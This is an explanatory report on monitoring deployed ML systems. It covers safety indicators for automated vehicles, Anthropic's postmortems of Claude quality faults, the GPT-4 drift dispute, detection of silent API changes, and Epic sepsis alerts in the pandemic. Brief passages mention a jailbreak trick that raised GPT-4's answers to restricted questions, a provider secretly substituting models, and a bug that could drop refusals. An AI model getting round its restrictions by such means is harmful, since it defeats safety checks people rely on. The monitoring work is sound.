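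| The test platform represents the real car | Someone has changed the car | Reports of changes to sensors or processors | Notice of a modification |
| Engineers developed the detector soundly | The car runs different software | Software version | An unapproved version |

An unapproved version suggests a technical defect, and images unlike the test data suggest an invalidated safety case. A rise in missed pedestrians fits either diagnosis, so the operator has to interpret it alongside the other monitors' results. The imagined detector did much better in tests than required, so the 10% margin in the first row is set to prompt an investigation while the detector still meets its requirement.

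After a trigger, engineers review every part of the argument that depends on the measurement. For a rise in missed pedestrians, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list several possibilities: the test evidence was misleading, the environment differs from what was expected, some subsystem is underperforming, or the trigger itself was badly chosen. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region. The team then has to document a rebuttal or act, for example by lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain places or grounding the fleet. If they restrict use, they write the restriction into the top claim of the safety case.

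Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow a rebuttal that the cars have had no significant incidents, or that other subsystems are compensating for the detector. Tests of the other subsystems in the same conditions can provide strong evidence, but a clean record is much weaker evidence. In the wet city, the detector misses 3.5 more pedestrians per 10,000 encounters than the claimed limit allows, and a missed pedestrian is often in no danger, so the fleet could drive for a long time without a collision.

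*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how clean records mislead organisations. Staff relax a safeguard a little to improve the service. Nothing bad happens, so they relax another, and the risk rises above the approved level while everyone grows more confident. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift" and distinguish it from drift in the operating environment because it comes from changes within the system. By the definitions used here, a relaxed safeguard that no longer meets its specification is a technical defect, even if somebody relaxed it on purpose.

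### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Deriving monitors from the safety argument can cover every assumption stated in it, but offers little protection against assumptions nobody noticed. For example, if the argument depends on people looking much the same in the rain as in the dry, and nobody noticed this, no monitor will track how many people are carrying umbrellas.

Ryan and McDermid give the example of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The driving system kept changing its classification of her and losing the information about her path. Counting how often the system changed its label for a single object might have revealed this weakness, whereas measuring fog or rain would not have. But someone would first have had to suspect that these changes mattered.

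A company that relies on indicators implicitly claims that they will reveal when the safety case fails. Ratiu and colleagues set out an argument pattern for this claim, with three supporting claims: that the company has chosen its indicators well, that it collects and analyses violations in time, and that it responds adequately. They then challenge these supporting claims in the same way as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy. The most basic challenge is that no set of indicators can catch every failure in an open and changing world.

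Ratiu and colleagues propose watching for signs that this is true in a particular case, though they don't claim to refute it. They would use "meta-SPIs", which are indicators about the other indicators. One records an accident, or a violated high-level claim, that no lower-level indicator had signalled. It shows that an assumption was missing from the list, though possibly only after someone has been hurt. Another detects when new violations of an indicator arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones. A third detects when violations continue after the company has responded, which would be a useful sign that a repair has treated the wrong cause. Ratiu and colleagues describe the work as initial, and they were still planning to validate the meta-SPIs when the paper appeared.

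### Updating an estimate of risk

A threshold gives only a yes-or-no answer, but Denney and Pai also calculate how much new observations should change the estimated risk. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensor data. If the runway markings are hidden, the aircraft may wander from the centreline and eventually leave the runway. One safeguard, the perception failover, is supposed to switch off the neural network before that happens.

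The calculation starts with the evidence from before deployment, when the failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai describe their knowledge of p, the probability that the failover works, with a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8). This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, proportional to p^23 (1 − p)^7, with a mean of 24/32, or 75%.

Suppose that staff then want to get more aircraft through, so they let the aircraft stray further before the failover acts. In the next ten runs under the same conditions, the failover violates its original requirement four times. The probability of six successes and four failures is proportional to p^6 (1 − p)^4. By Bayes' theorem, the updated curve is proportional to the product of the two expressions:

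```
p^23 (1 − p)^7  ×  p^6 (1 − p)^4  =  p^29 (1 − p)^11
```

This is Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30/42, or 71.4%. In effect, the update adds the new successes and failures to the old ones.

Four failures of this safeguard also mean that the markings were hidden on at least four of the ten runs. The safety case put the probability of hidden markings at 5%, with a distribution that carries as much weight as 200 earlier runs. Adding four in ten gives 14 in 210, or 6.7%. Denney and Pai feed both new estimates into a model that links causes, safeguards and accidents:

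| | Before deployment | After ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failover works | 75% | 71.4% |
| Markings hidden | 5% | 6.7% |
| Aircraft leaves the runway | 1.60 in 100,000 | 2.39 in 100,000 |

The risk is now 1.49 times the approved level, although it is still officially classed as "low". If staff also delay the emergency braking, the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and breaches the safety target even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

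These numbers are illustrative and come from neither a simulation nor a deployed aircraft, but they show how an update can understate a change. The failures are poor evidence that the failover has become worse, because a failover that still worked 75% of the time would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten runs. The hidden markings are much stronger evidence of a change. If the true rate were 5%, markings would be hidden in four or more of ten runs only about once in a thousand times. Yet the estimate rises only to 6.7%, because the 200 old runs far outweigh the ten new ones. A team that read only the updated risk would see a moderate increase, whereas a direct check of the assumption would suggest that the old data no longer describe this runway.

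### Who sets the limit

Denney and Pai also derive an alarm limit of two failures in ten runs for the failover. But a failover that worked exactly as well as it did in the tests would exceed this limit 47% of the time. Staff who get so many false alarms will reasonably want a looser limit.

A company with a commercial reason to avoid alarms can make the same request. In the wet city, a limit of 20% on the rain share would raise no alarm at 15%, although the claim fails at 11%. The company could still truthfully say that it monitors its assumptions. A limit's usefulness depends on the calculation that connects it to the claim, so engineers should write that calculation into the safety case before deployment, along with the expected rate of false alarms. If false alarms are too frequent, collecting more data before each decision is usually the better remedy.

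Denney and Pai also require staff who relax a safeguard to keep counting failures by its original requirement. If staff had redefined failure to match the relaxed failover, some or all of the four failures would not have been counted.

### An update that reacts to violations at once

Old evidence can outweigh new evidence even more heavily in machine learning, where test sets are large. Herd and Heinemann worked with a traffic cone detector that had found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. Ten more misses in a row would lower the rate only to 95.3%, even though they might mean that a car is driving into a construction site.

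They therefore chose to update with subjective logic rather than Bayes' theorem. Subjective logic expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. The indicator is calculated over ten video frames at a time, and a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Three violations in ten frames give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

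The method first merges this opinion with the existing opinion about the detector, which reduces uncertainty. It then penalizes violations by moving part of the belief in the claim to disbelief. Confidence therefore rises slowly over clean frames and drops immediately after a violation. As a result, the number no longer estimates how often the detector is right. It works as an alarm that takes past frames into account, and an operator should not use it in a risk calculation like Denney and Pai's.

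Herd and Heinemann demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, so the monitor could count misses as they happened. A real car doesn't have this information. Herd and Heinemann list accurate data collection and the choice of thresholds as limitations.

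Published evidence from systems in service is rare in this field. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents prototype software that re-evaluates an assurance case automatically from runtime data, and applies its approach to a case study of an autonomous underwater vehicle. Such work shows that the calculations and software are feasible, but it gives little evidence of how many false alarms a working fleet would produce, or whether managers would ground vehicles that had not yet hurt anyone.

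### Estimating performance situation by situation

The rain example was easy because the safety case gave separate miss rates for heavy rain and for everything else. Many operators have only one overall figure. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method that divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate estimate for each, again in subjective logic. The method also estimates how often each situation occurs. It combines both sets of estimates into an overall figure, as in the rain calculation, but carries through the uncertainty in each one.

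Sometimes the system can't identify with certainty which situation it is in. If it assigns rain a probability of 80% when the detector fails, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

The researchers first simulated 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates, and the method recovered the rates for all eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. They then applied it to an object detector and a public collection of road images called BDD100K. This was a test on stored, labelled images, with no car in service. The estimates for people were:

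| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The overall figure doesn't show how the system performs in fog. Twenty-two people is a small sample, and it is effectively smaller if several of them appear in the same image. But an operator doesn't need a precise figure to see that a safety case relying on 65% has no support for fog at dawn. They can keep the system out of such conditions or collect more data in them. Herd and colleagues also found that combining the situations gave the same average as pooling all the images, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, so the pooled figure had made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

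With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. When the researchers changed their initial guess for foggy dawns from 10% to 90%, the estimate rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. The estimate for clear days hardly changed. The problem grows with every condition added to the list, since ten conditions with three possible values each make 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data. The overall figure covers only situations that someone has defined, so this method can also miss a condition that nobody listed, such as umbrellas.

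The method also does not discount old evidence. Suppose the detector's success rate on clear days fell from 65% to 50%, and the operator added 1,000 new cases to the 4,242 old ones. The estimate would fall only to 62.1%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that outdated observations can make the method overconfident, and they leave discounting them to future work. Until the method can do this, operators should also look at each situation's most recent cases separately.

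## Claude's degraded answers in 2025 and 2026

The AI developer Anthropic has twice investigated complaints that its language model, Claude, had got worse. The first complaints came in August 2025 and the second in March 2026. Each time, the company traced the problem to three changes it had made. Four of the six were faults, and the other two were deliberate changes with side effects that users disliked.

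### Three overlapping faults in 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on 5 August. Those servers were set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the way traffic is shared among servers, misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

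About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can affect that many people. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and each is routed independently, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore got several bad answers in a row, while others noticed nothing.

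The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Such output is easy to recognise as a defect, since no change in what users ask would make stray Thai characters correct in an English answer. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

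The third fault was in how Claude chooses its next token. Some steps of the probability calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out. Engineers had added a workaround for one such case in December 2024. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround. They did not know that it had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which now sometimes returned completely wrong results.

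This bug was hard to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually isolated a short piece of code that failed on TPUs but worked on ordinary processors. They confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, and complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

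### Two deliberate changes and a fault in 2026

The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, lists three changes:

| Change | In force | What Anthropic intended | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the answers less intelligent |
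| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Clear it once, after an hour without activity | The software cleared it again at every later turn |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | Worse code |

Only the middle row describes a technical defect. The change to reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks before it answers, involved no bug because the software worked as its designers intended. Anthropic made medium effort the default after its own tests showed slightly worse results with much less waiting, and it explained the change to users in the product. Most users kept the new default, but many complained, and Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off.

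Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made a particular edit. A bug cleared that older reasoning as Claude worked, leaving it with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The same bug stopped the software from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

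The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic had tested it for weeks without seeing any harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction included. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and if there were many, one could fall by chance. But the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely.

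*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports widespread speculation that the company was really rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic conceded that demand had strained its infrastructure, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes. The motive matters to customers, but it does not change the diagnosis, because restoring the old settings would fix the problems whatever the motive.

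InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had begun to research less before editing files and to reason less deeply. That fits Anthropic's explanation well. The figures in Nolan's article are less helpful because they don't isolate the effect of any of the three changes. One security firm measured a 47% drop in code quality, while another found vulnerabilities in 52% of the tasks it gave Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

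### Signs of a changed system

If Claude had stayed the same and programmers had started on harder projects, results would have worsened on every platform at about the same time, and reinstalling old software would not have helped.

The degradation varied by platform, product and session. In 2025 misrouting peaked at 16% in Anthropic's main figure for Sonnet 4, but at only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The corrupted characters never appeared on either of those services. In 2026 Claude Code got worse while the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude, was unaffected. Even on the same product, two sessions with identical tasks could differ, because Claude could become forgetful after a programmer took a long break.

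The timing also suggested a software cause, since every problem began with a release or a change of settings. Complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, the day of the load-balancing change, but the change was so routine that nobody at Anthropic immediately suspected it.

Recovery after a rollback would be the best confirmation, but Anthropic published no measurements of quality before and after. Its strongest published causal evidence is the prompt experiment, in which engineers could remove one instruction without changing the rest of the system.

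### How often the cause is ordinary software

Past outages also made a software cause likely from the start. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined failures of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running one system across many computers. Slides from a 2021 USENIX conference, which cite this work, list badly checked releases, load balancing and unexpected interactions between systems as the usual causes. A load-balancing change made Anthropic's misrouting worse, and the company's 2026 bug arose where three parts of the product interacted.

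*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious ones, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, partly because engineers on call prefer quick remedies such as a rollback. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other services. It was often users who noticed wrong output.

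Monitors detect obvious failures such as timeouts more reliably than slightly worse answers, which are harder to count. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) analysed 156 severe incidents at Microsoft, of which monitors had detected about 74%. About 60% of the incidents were failures of the software that runs the model, and two fifths of those were timeouts.

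These figures justify checking the software first, but they don't show that changes in the operating context are rare. The studies draw on outage records, which would not include a hospital whose patients had changed without causing an outage. Chen, Yan and colleagues classed only 14.5% of the incidents as invalid output, so most of the recorded incidents didn't look like a fall in accuracy either.

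### Why the evaluations missed the problems

When the misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, it could lower a test score by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted answer was wrong, and ordinary noise would hide a drop that small. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still succeed after a bad step. Anthropic's evaluations also did not run continuously on the servers that customers used, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

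Anthropic then promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, in effect a permanent replay test. These evaluations should catch another case of widespread misrouting. But evaluations that call the API directly would not have revealed the 2026 problems, which arose in the products built on top of it. Some staff were not using the public build of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug when engineers tried to reproduce it. The bug also occurred only in sessions that had been left for an hour and then resumed, which few tests would include.

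The overlapping faults looked like random variation. On 30 August 2025, a Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's own service could have encountered misrouting, stray characters and possibly the compiler bug, while a Haiku 3.5 user could have encountered only the compiler bug. The stray characters had stopped for Opus 4.1 users two days earlier, and a Sonnet 4 user on Amazon's service would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. In 2026, none of the three changes was in force between 10 and 16 April, so Claude Code should have recovered for six days and then got worse again.

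Better statistics would have helped with the smaller losses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing two versions question by question, because only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong give evidence of which is better. If the versions are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour one as the other.

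Suppose the old version answers about half of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one scores three points lower. If an analyst compares only the two totals, as though they came from separate sets of questions, chance alone would produce such a drop about 9% of the time. Comparing the answers question by question might show that the versions disagree on 100 questions, with the old one right on 65 and the new one on 35. If each version were equally likely to be right on those questions, the chance of the old one getting 65 or more would be less than 0.2%. With enough questions, this method can attribute losses as small as 0.3% to a real change. Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, since these cost money and add nothing to the comparison.

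The method still depends on the questions. If none of them involves resuming an idle session, the method will miss a bug that appears only when one is resumed, however careful the statistics are.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Evaluations can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting a collapse in ability where there was none. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

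Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Neither version usually did the division. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both would have scored around 50%. The programming result came about because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, and the study had not checked whether the code was correct without them.

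Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability. They were right about the tests, and Zou himself told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall. But as Narayanan and Kapoor also point out, a change in behaviour can still cause problems for people who depend on the model. If a company runs GPT-4's code automatically, a few extra marks can break the company's software, even if the model is as capable as before. A safety case for such a product would rest on what the model does with the company's actual prompts.

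The 2023 case also differs from Claude's because OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so customers could know that two versions existed. In August 2025, a request for Sonnet 4 could go to a misconfigured server under the same model name.

### What the faults did to the safety evidence

While the faults in Anthropic's system lasted, some customers were using a system that had not been tested, so every earlier test result, for safety as much as for programming, became weaker evidence about the answers they received. The compiler bug could remove the most probable next token. If that token would have started a refusal to help with something dangerous, Claude would have had to start its answer differently. Anthropic reports no such case, and Claude might well have refused a few words later, but tests of the system without the bug cannot show whether it would have.

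Misrouting a small share of requests can matter a great deal when a safety claim concerns rare failures. Suppose tests show that a model gives a harmful answer to one dangerous request in 1,000. If 0.8% of requests go to misconfigured servers that nobody has tested, the worst possible rate is about nine in 1,000. That figure assumes that every misrouted dangerous request gets a harmful answer, which is very unlikely, but getting a realistic figure requires running the safety tests on those servers.

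Neither of Anthropic's reports states whether anyone ran safety evaluations on the faulty configurations or repeated them after the repairs. The 2025 report mentions safety evaluations once, in a list of the checks the company ordinarily makes, and the 2026 report doesn't mention them. Anthropic may have done this work privately, but outsiders have no way to know.

For the faults, the earlier test results apply again once the tested system is restored, provided that it really is the same system. After the compiler bug, Anthropic replaced a fast approximation with an exact calculation and warned that the choice of tokens might change slightly. The difference is probably harmless, but the repaired system is a new version and should be tested itself.

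Deliberate changes create a more lasting problem, because nobody plans to reverse them. Safety results from a model working at high effort don't automatically apply at medium effort. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published benchmark scores and then changed the standing instructions used to get them. The objection would be stronger if the published results were about safety.

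Chen and colleagues give some idea of how much safety-related behaviour can change between versions. They asked both versions of GPT-4 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, and the share answered fell from 21% to 5%. When they added a well-known trick for getting round a model's restrictions, the share fell from 78% to 31%. Safety on these tests improved between the same two versions whose accuracy on prime numbers had apparently collapsed, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about safety.

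### Detecting a silent change from outside

Customers who build on a model can check for themselves whether it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the model the letter "x" and records the probabilities it gives for the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages. It can detect one extra step of training, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

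The researchers watched 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of what had happened. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from an infrastructure change, so an alarm shows only that something needs investigating.

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, disclose these probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model normally gives the same answer each time, but on these prompts it switches between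 two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the answers disappears. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The provider's public change log confirmed one of them, in which a different and larger model had replaced the original.

They cite Anthropic's 2025 faults as a reason for such monitoring, but their method would probably have missed the misrouting. It sends 15 requests a day, and when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the chance that any of those 15 would be affected was only 11%. Even at 16%, most answers would have come from healthy servers, and the method reports a change only when the answers differ strongly for at least four days. It would also have missed the 2026 reasoning bug, because it uses one-word prompts, which involve no earlier reasoning that could be lost.

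Detecting a fault that affects only some requests requires methods designed for mixtures of outputs. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of generated text and can detect a difference in how much of it came from each of two models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses a dishonest provider who substitutes another model for only some requests, which looks much like accidental misrouting to customers. Its test uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but it requires full access to a reference copy of the genuine model. Anthropic has such a copy of Claude and could run a test of this kind on its own service, but customers don't have one.

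## Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts from its sepsis model, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts.

The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also supplies hospitals with electronic health records. The first version, released in 2018, is a formula that weighs a patient's age, laboratory results, medication and other facts to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic recommends that a score of 6 or higher trigger an alert. Staff then check the patient for sepsis and, if they suspect it, usually give antibiotics and fluids.

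### What the alert counts show

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
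| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients stayed away. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from the remaining 6,634 patients, and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14.4%. That is the most that the missing patients can explain, and it leaves 410 extra alerts a day. If the missing patients would have triggered alerts at the average rate, the remaining patients would have produced only 622 alerts, leaving 741 to explain.

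The weekly figures suggest that the healthier patients left first and that something else changed afterwards. In the week after the first case, the number of patients fell by 1,237 but the number of daily alerts fell by only ten. Between the second and third weeks, the number of patients fell by 227, while the number of daily alerts rose by 321.

The patients who remained or arrived in hospital may have been sicker, so that more of them had sepsis. COVID-19 itself may have caused sepsis, since both viruses and bacteria can cause it. Or the model may have flagged COVID-19 patients who did not have sepsis. The first version uses antibiotics as a predictor, so if doctors gave them to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, scores would have risen in people who had no bacterial infection.

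A covariate shift, here a different mix of patients, can also produce more false alarms. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the model's second version at three hospitals in the Boston area. Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged about 1% of those under 34, 9% of those aged 34 to 69 and 32% of those over 69. The oldest group accounted for about a quarter of hospital stays. If that share doubled, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from about 12% to about 19%.

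Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Doctors could probably have detected a halving in the share of correct alerts by reviewing a few hundred from before the pandemic and a few hundred from the first wave. Alerts rose across four separate health systems as COVID-19 patients arrived, so a software fault is an unlikely cause, and reinstalling the approved version would probably have changed nothing.

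### Why accurate alerts might not have been enough

Neither Epic nor the University of Michigan appears to have published a safety case for the alerts. The assumptions in this table are therefore a reconstruction, based on how hospitals used the model:

| Reconstructed assumption | Spring 2020 |
|---|---|
| Patients resemble those for whom Epic developed the model | False: a third of the usual patients were missing and a new disease had arrived |
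| Alerts are right often enough to justify checking the patient | Unknown |
| The usual response to sepsis suits the patients who trigger alerts | Doubtful for COVID-19 |
| Staff have time to check every alert | Doubtful: Michigan's nurses reported too many |

The third assumption could fail even if every alert was accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their sepsis routines around bacterial infections. Antibiotics do not work against a virus, so an alert could correctly identify a COVID-19 patient whose organs were failing and prompt a treatment that did little good. Staff might also learn nothing new from the alert. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 during the first wave died or needed intensive care, and a nurse would probably not need a score to know that such a patient was in danger.

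The fourth assumption depends on the number of alerts as well as their accuracy. Suppose that 12% of alerts were right both before and during the first wave, the figure that an earlier validation of the first version found for admitted patients. The 24 hospitals would have had 839 false alarms per day before the pandemic and 1,199 per day three weeks after their first cases. Because there were fewer patients in hospital, false alarms per 100 patients would have risen from about 8 to 18. A nurse looking after the same number of patients would have had more than twice as many false alarms, but a dashboard of the share of correct alerts would have shown no change.

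A useful safety performance indicator would therefore have been the number of alerts per nurse per shift, with a limit based on how many a nurse can check properly. A hospital could have calculated this number the same day, because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis.

### Pausing, raising the threshold or retraining

Pausing the alerts was quick and dealt with both the workload and the unsuitable response. Any harm from the pause depended on how many patients the alerts had been helping, and later evidence suggests that the first version helped few. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct, counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert. In half the cases with both an alert and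 sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

Michigan may have lost more than these figures suggest. Most of the Houston patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, so they probably differed from the population Epic developed the model for. But even in the earlier validation, which produced the 12% figure, the alerts caught only a third of cases. Michigan eventually switched the first version's alerts back on and was using them when it moved to the second version in 2024.

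A higher threshold would have preserved some alerts. The 24 hospitals would have had to silence 30% of their alerts to return to 953 a day, or 54% to return to alerts for 9.4% of patients. A higher threshold silences the lowest scores first, so if COVID-19 patients had high scores, many of the lost alerts would have been for patients in the early stages of bacterial sepsis, whom the usual treatment could have helped most. Before raising the threshold, a hospital would need to know which patients had which scores.

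Retraining would have taken longest because it requires patients whose diagnosis is already known. There were not many a few weeks into the pandemic, and doctors would first have had to decide whether organ failure caused by COVID-19 should count as sepsis. Retraining also would not have changed the routine for treating those patients. Pausing was probably the best choice in April 2020, as long as someone then reviewed enough cases to choose between the other two.

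### A label-free monitor in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a Toronto study by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), provides better evidence for retraining. The researchers used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven hospitals. Their model predicted death within two weeks rather than sepsis. They trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

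Their monitor compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. It does not require records of which patients died. The share of patients with a sepsis alert is a cruder measure of the same kind.

The monitor detected no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but it did detect shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, when the researchers looked at 14 days of data at a time. A hospital that had waited for several months of data would have missed them.

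Ordinary changes in hospital practice also caused shifts. When doctors at one hospital changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, the model's area under the curve (AUC) for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the monitor detected no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. Operators therefore can't judge the size of a shift by how important the change in practice seems.

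Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic. But the researchers only simulated deployment, so the model never affected these patients' care. In a real deployment, doctors would act on the model's predictions, which would change the records used to train its next version.

### When a model's success looks like error

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes how a useful model can appear to get worse. Clinicians treat the patients it flags, the predicted harm does not occur, and the prediction looks wrong. The more effective the model and the treatment are, the faster the model appears to decline.

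Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, unless they get early treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 40 cases:

| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 10 | 10 |
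| Alerts that appear correct | 40% | 20% |
| Cases of shock the model had flagged | 80% | 67% |

Both measures of accuracy get worse, even though 20 patients avoided septic shock. If the treatment always prevented septic shock, every alert would look like a false alarm.

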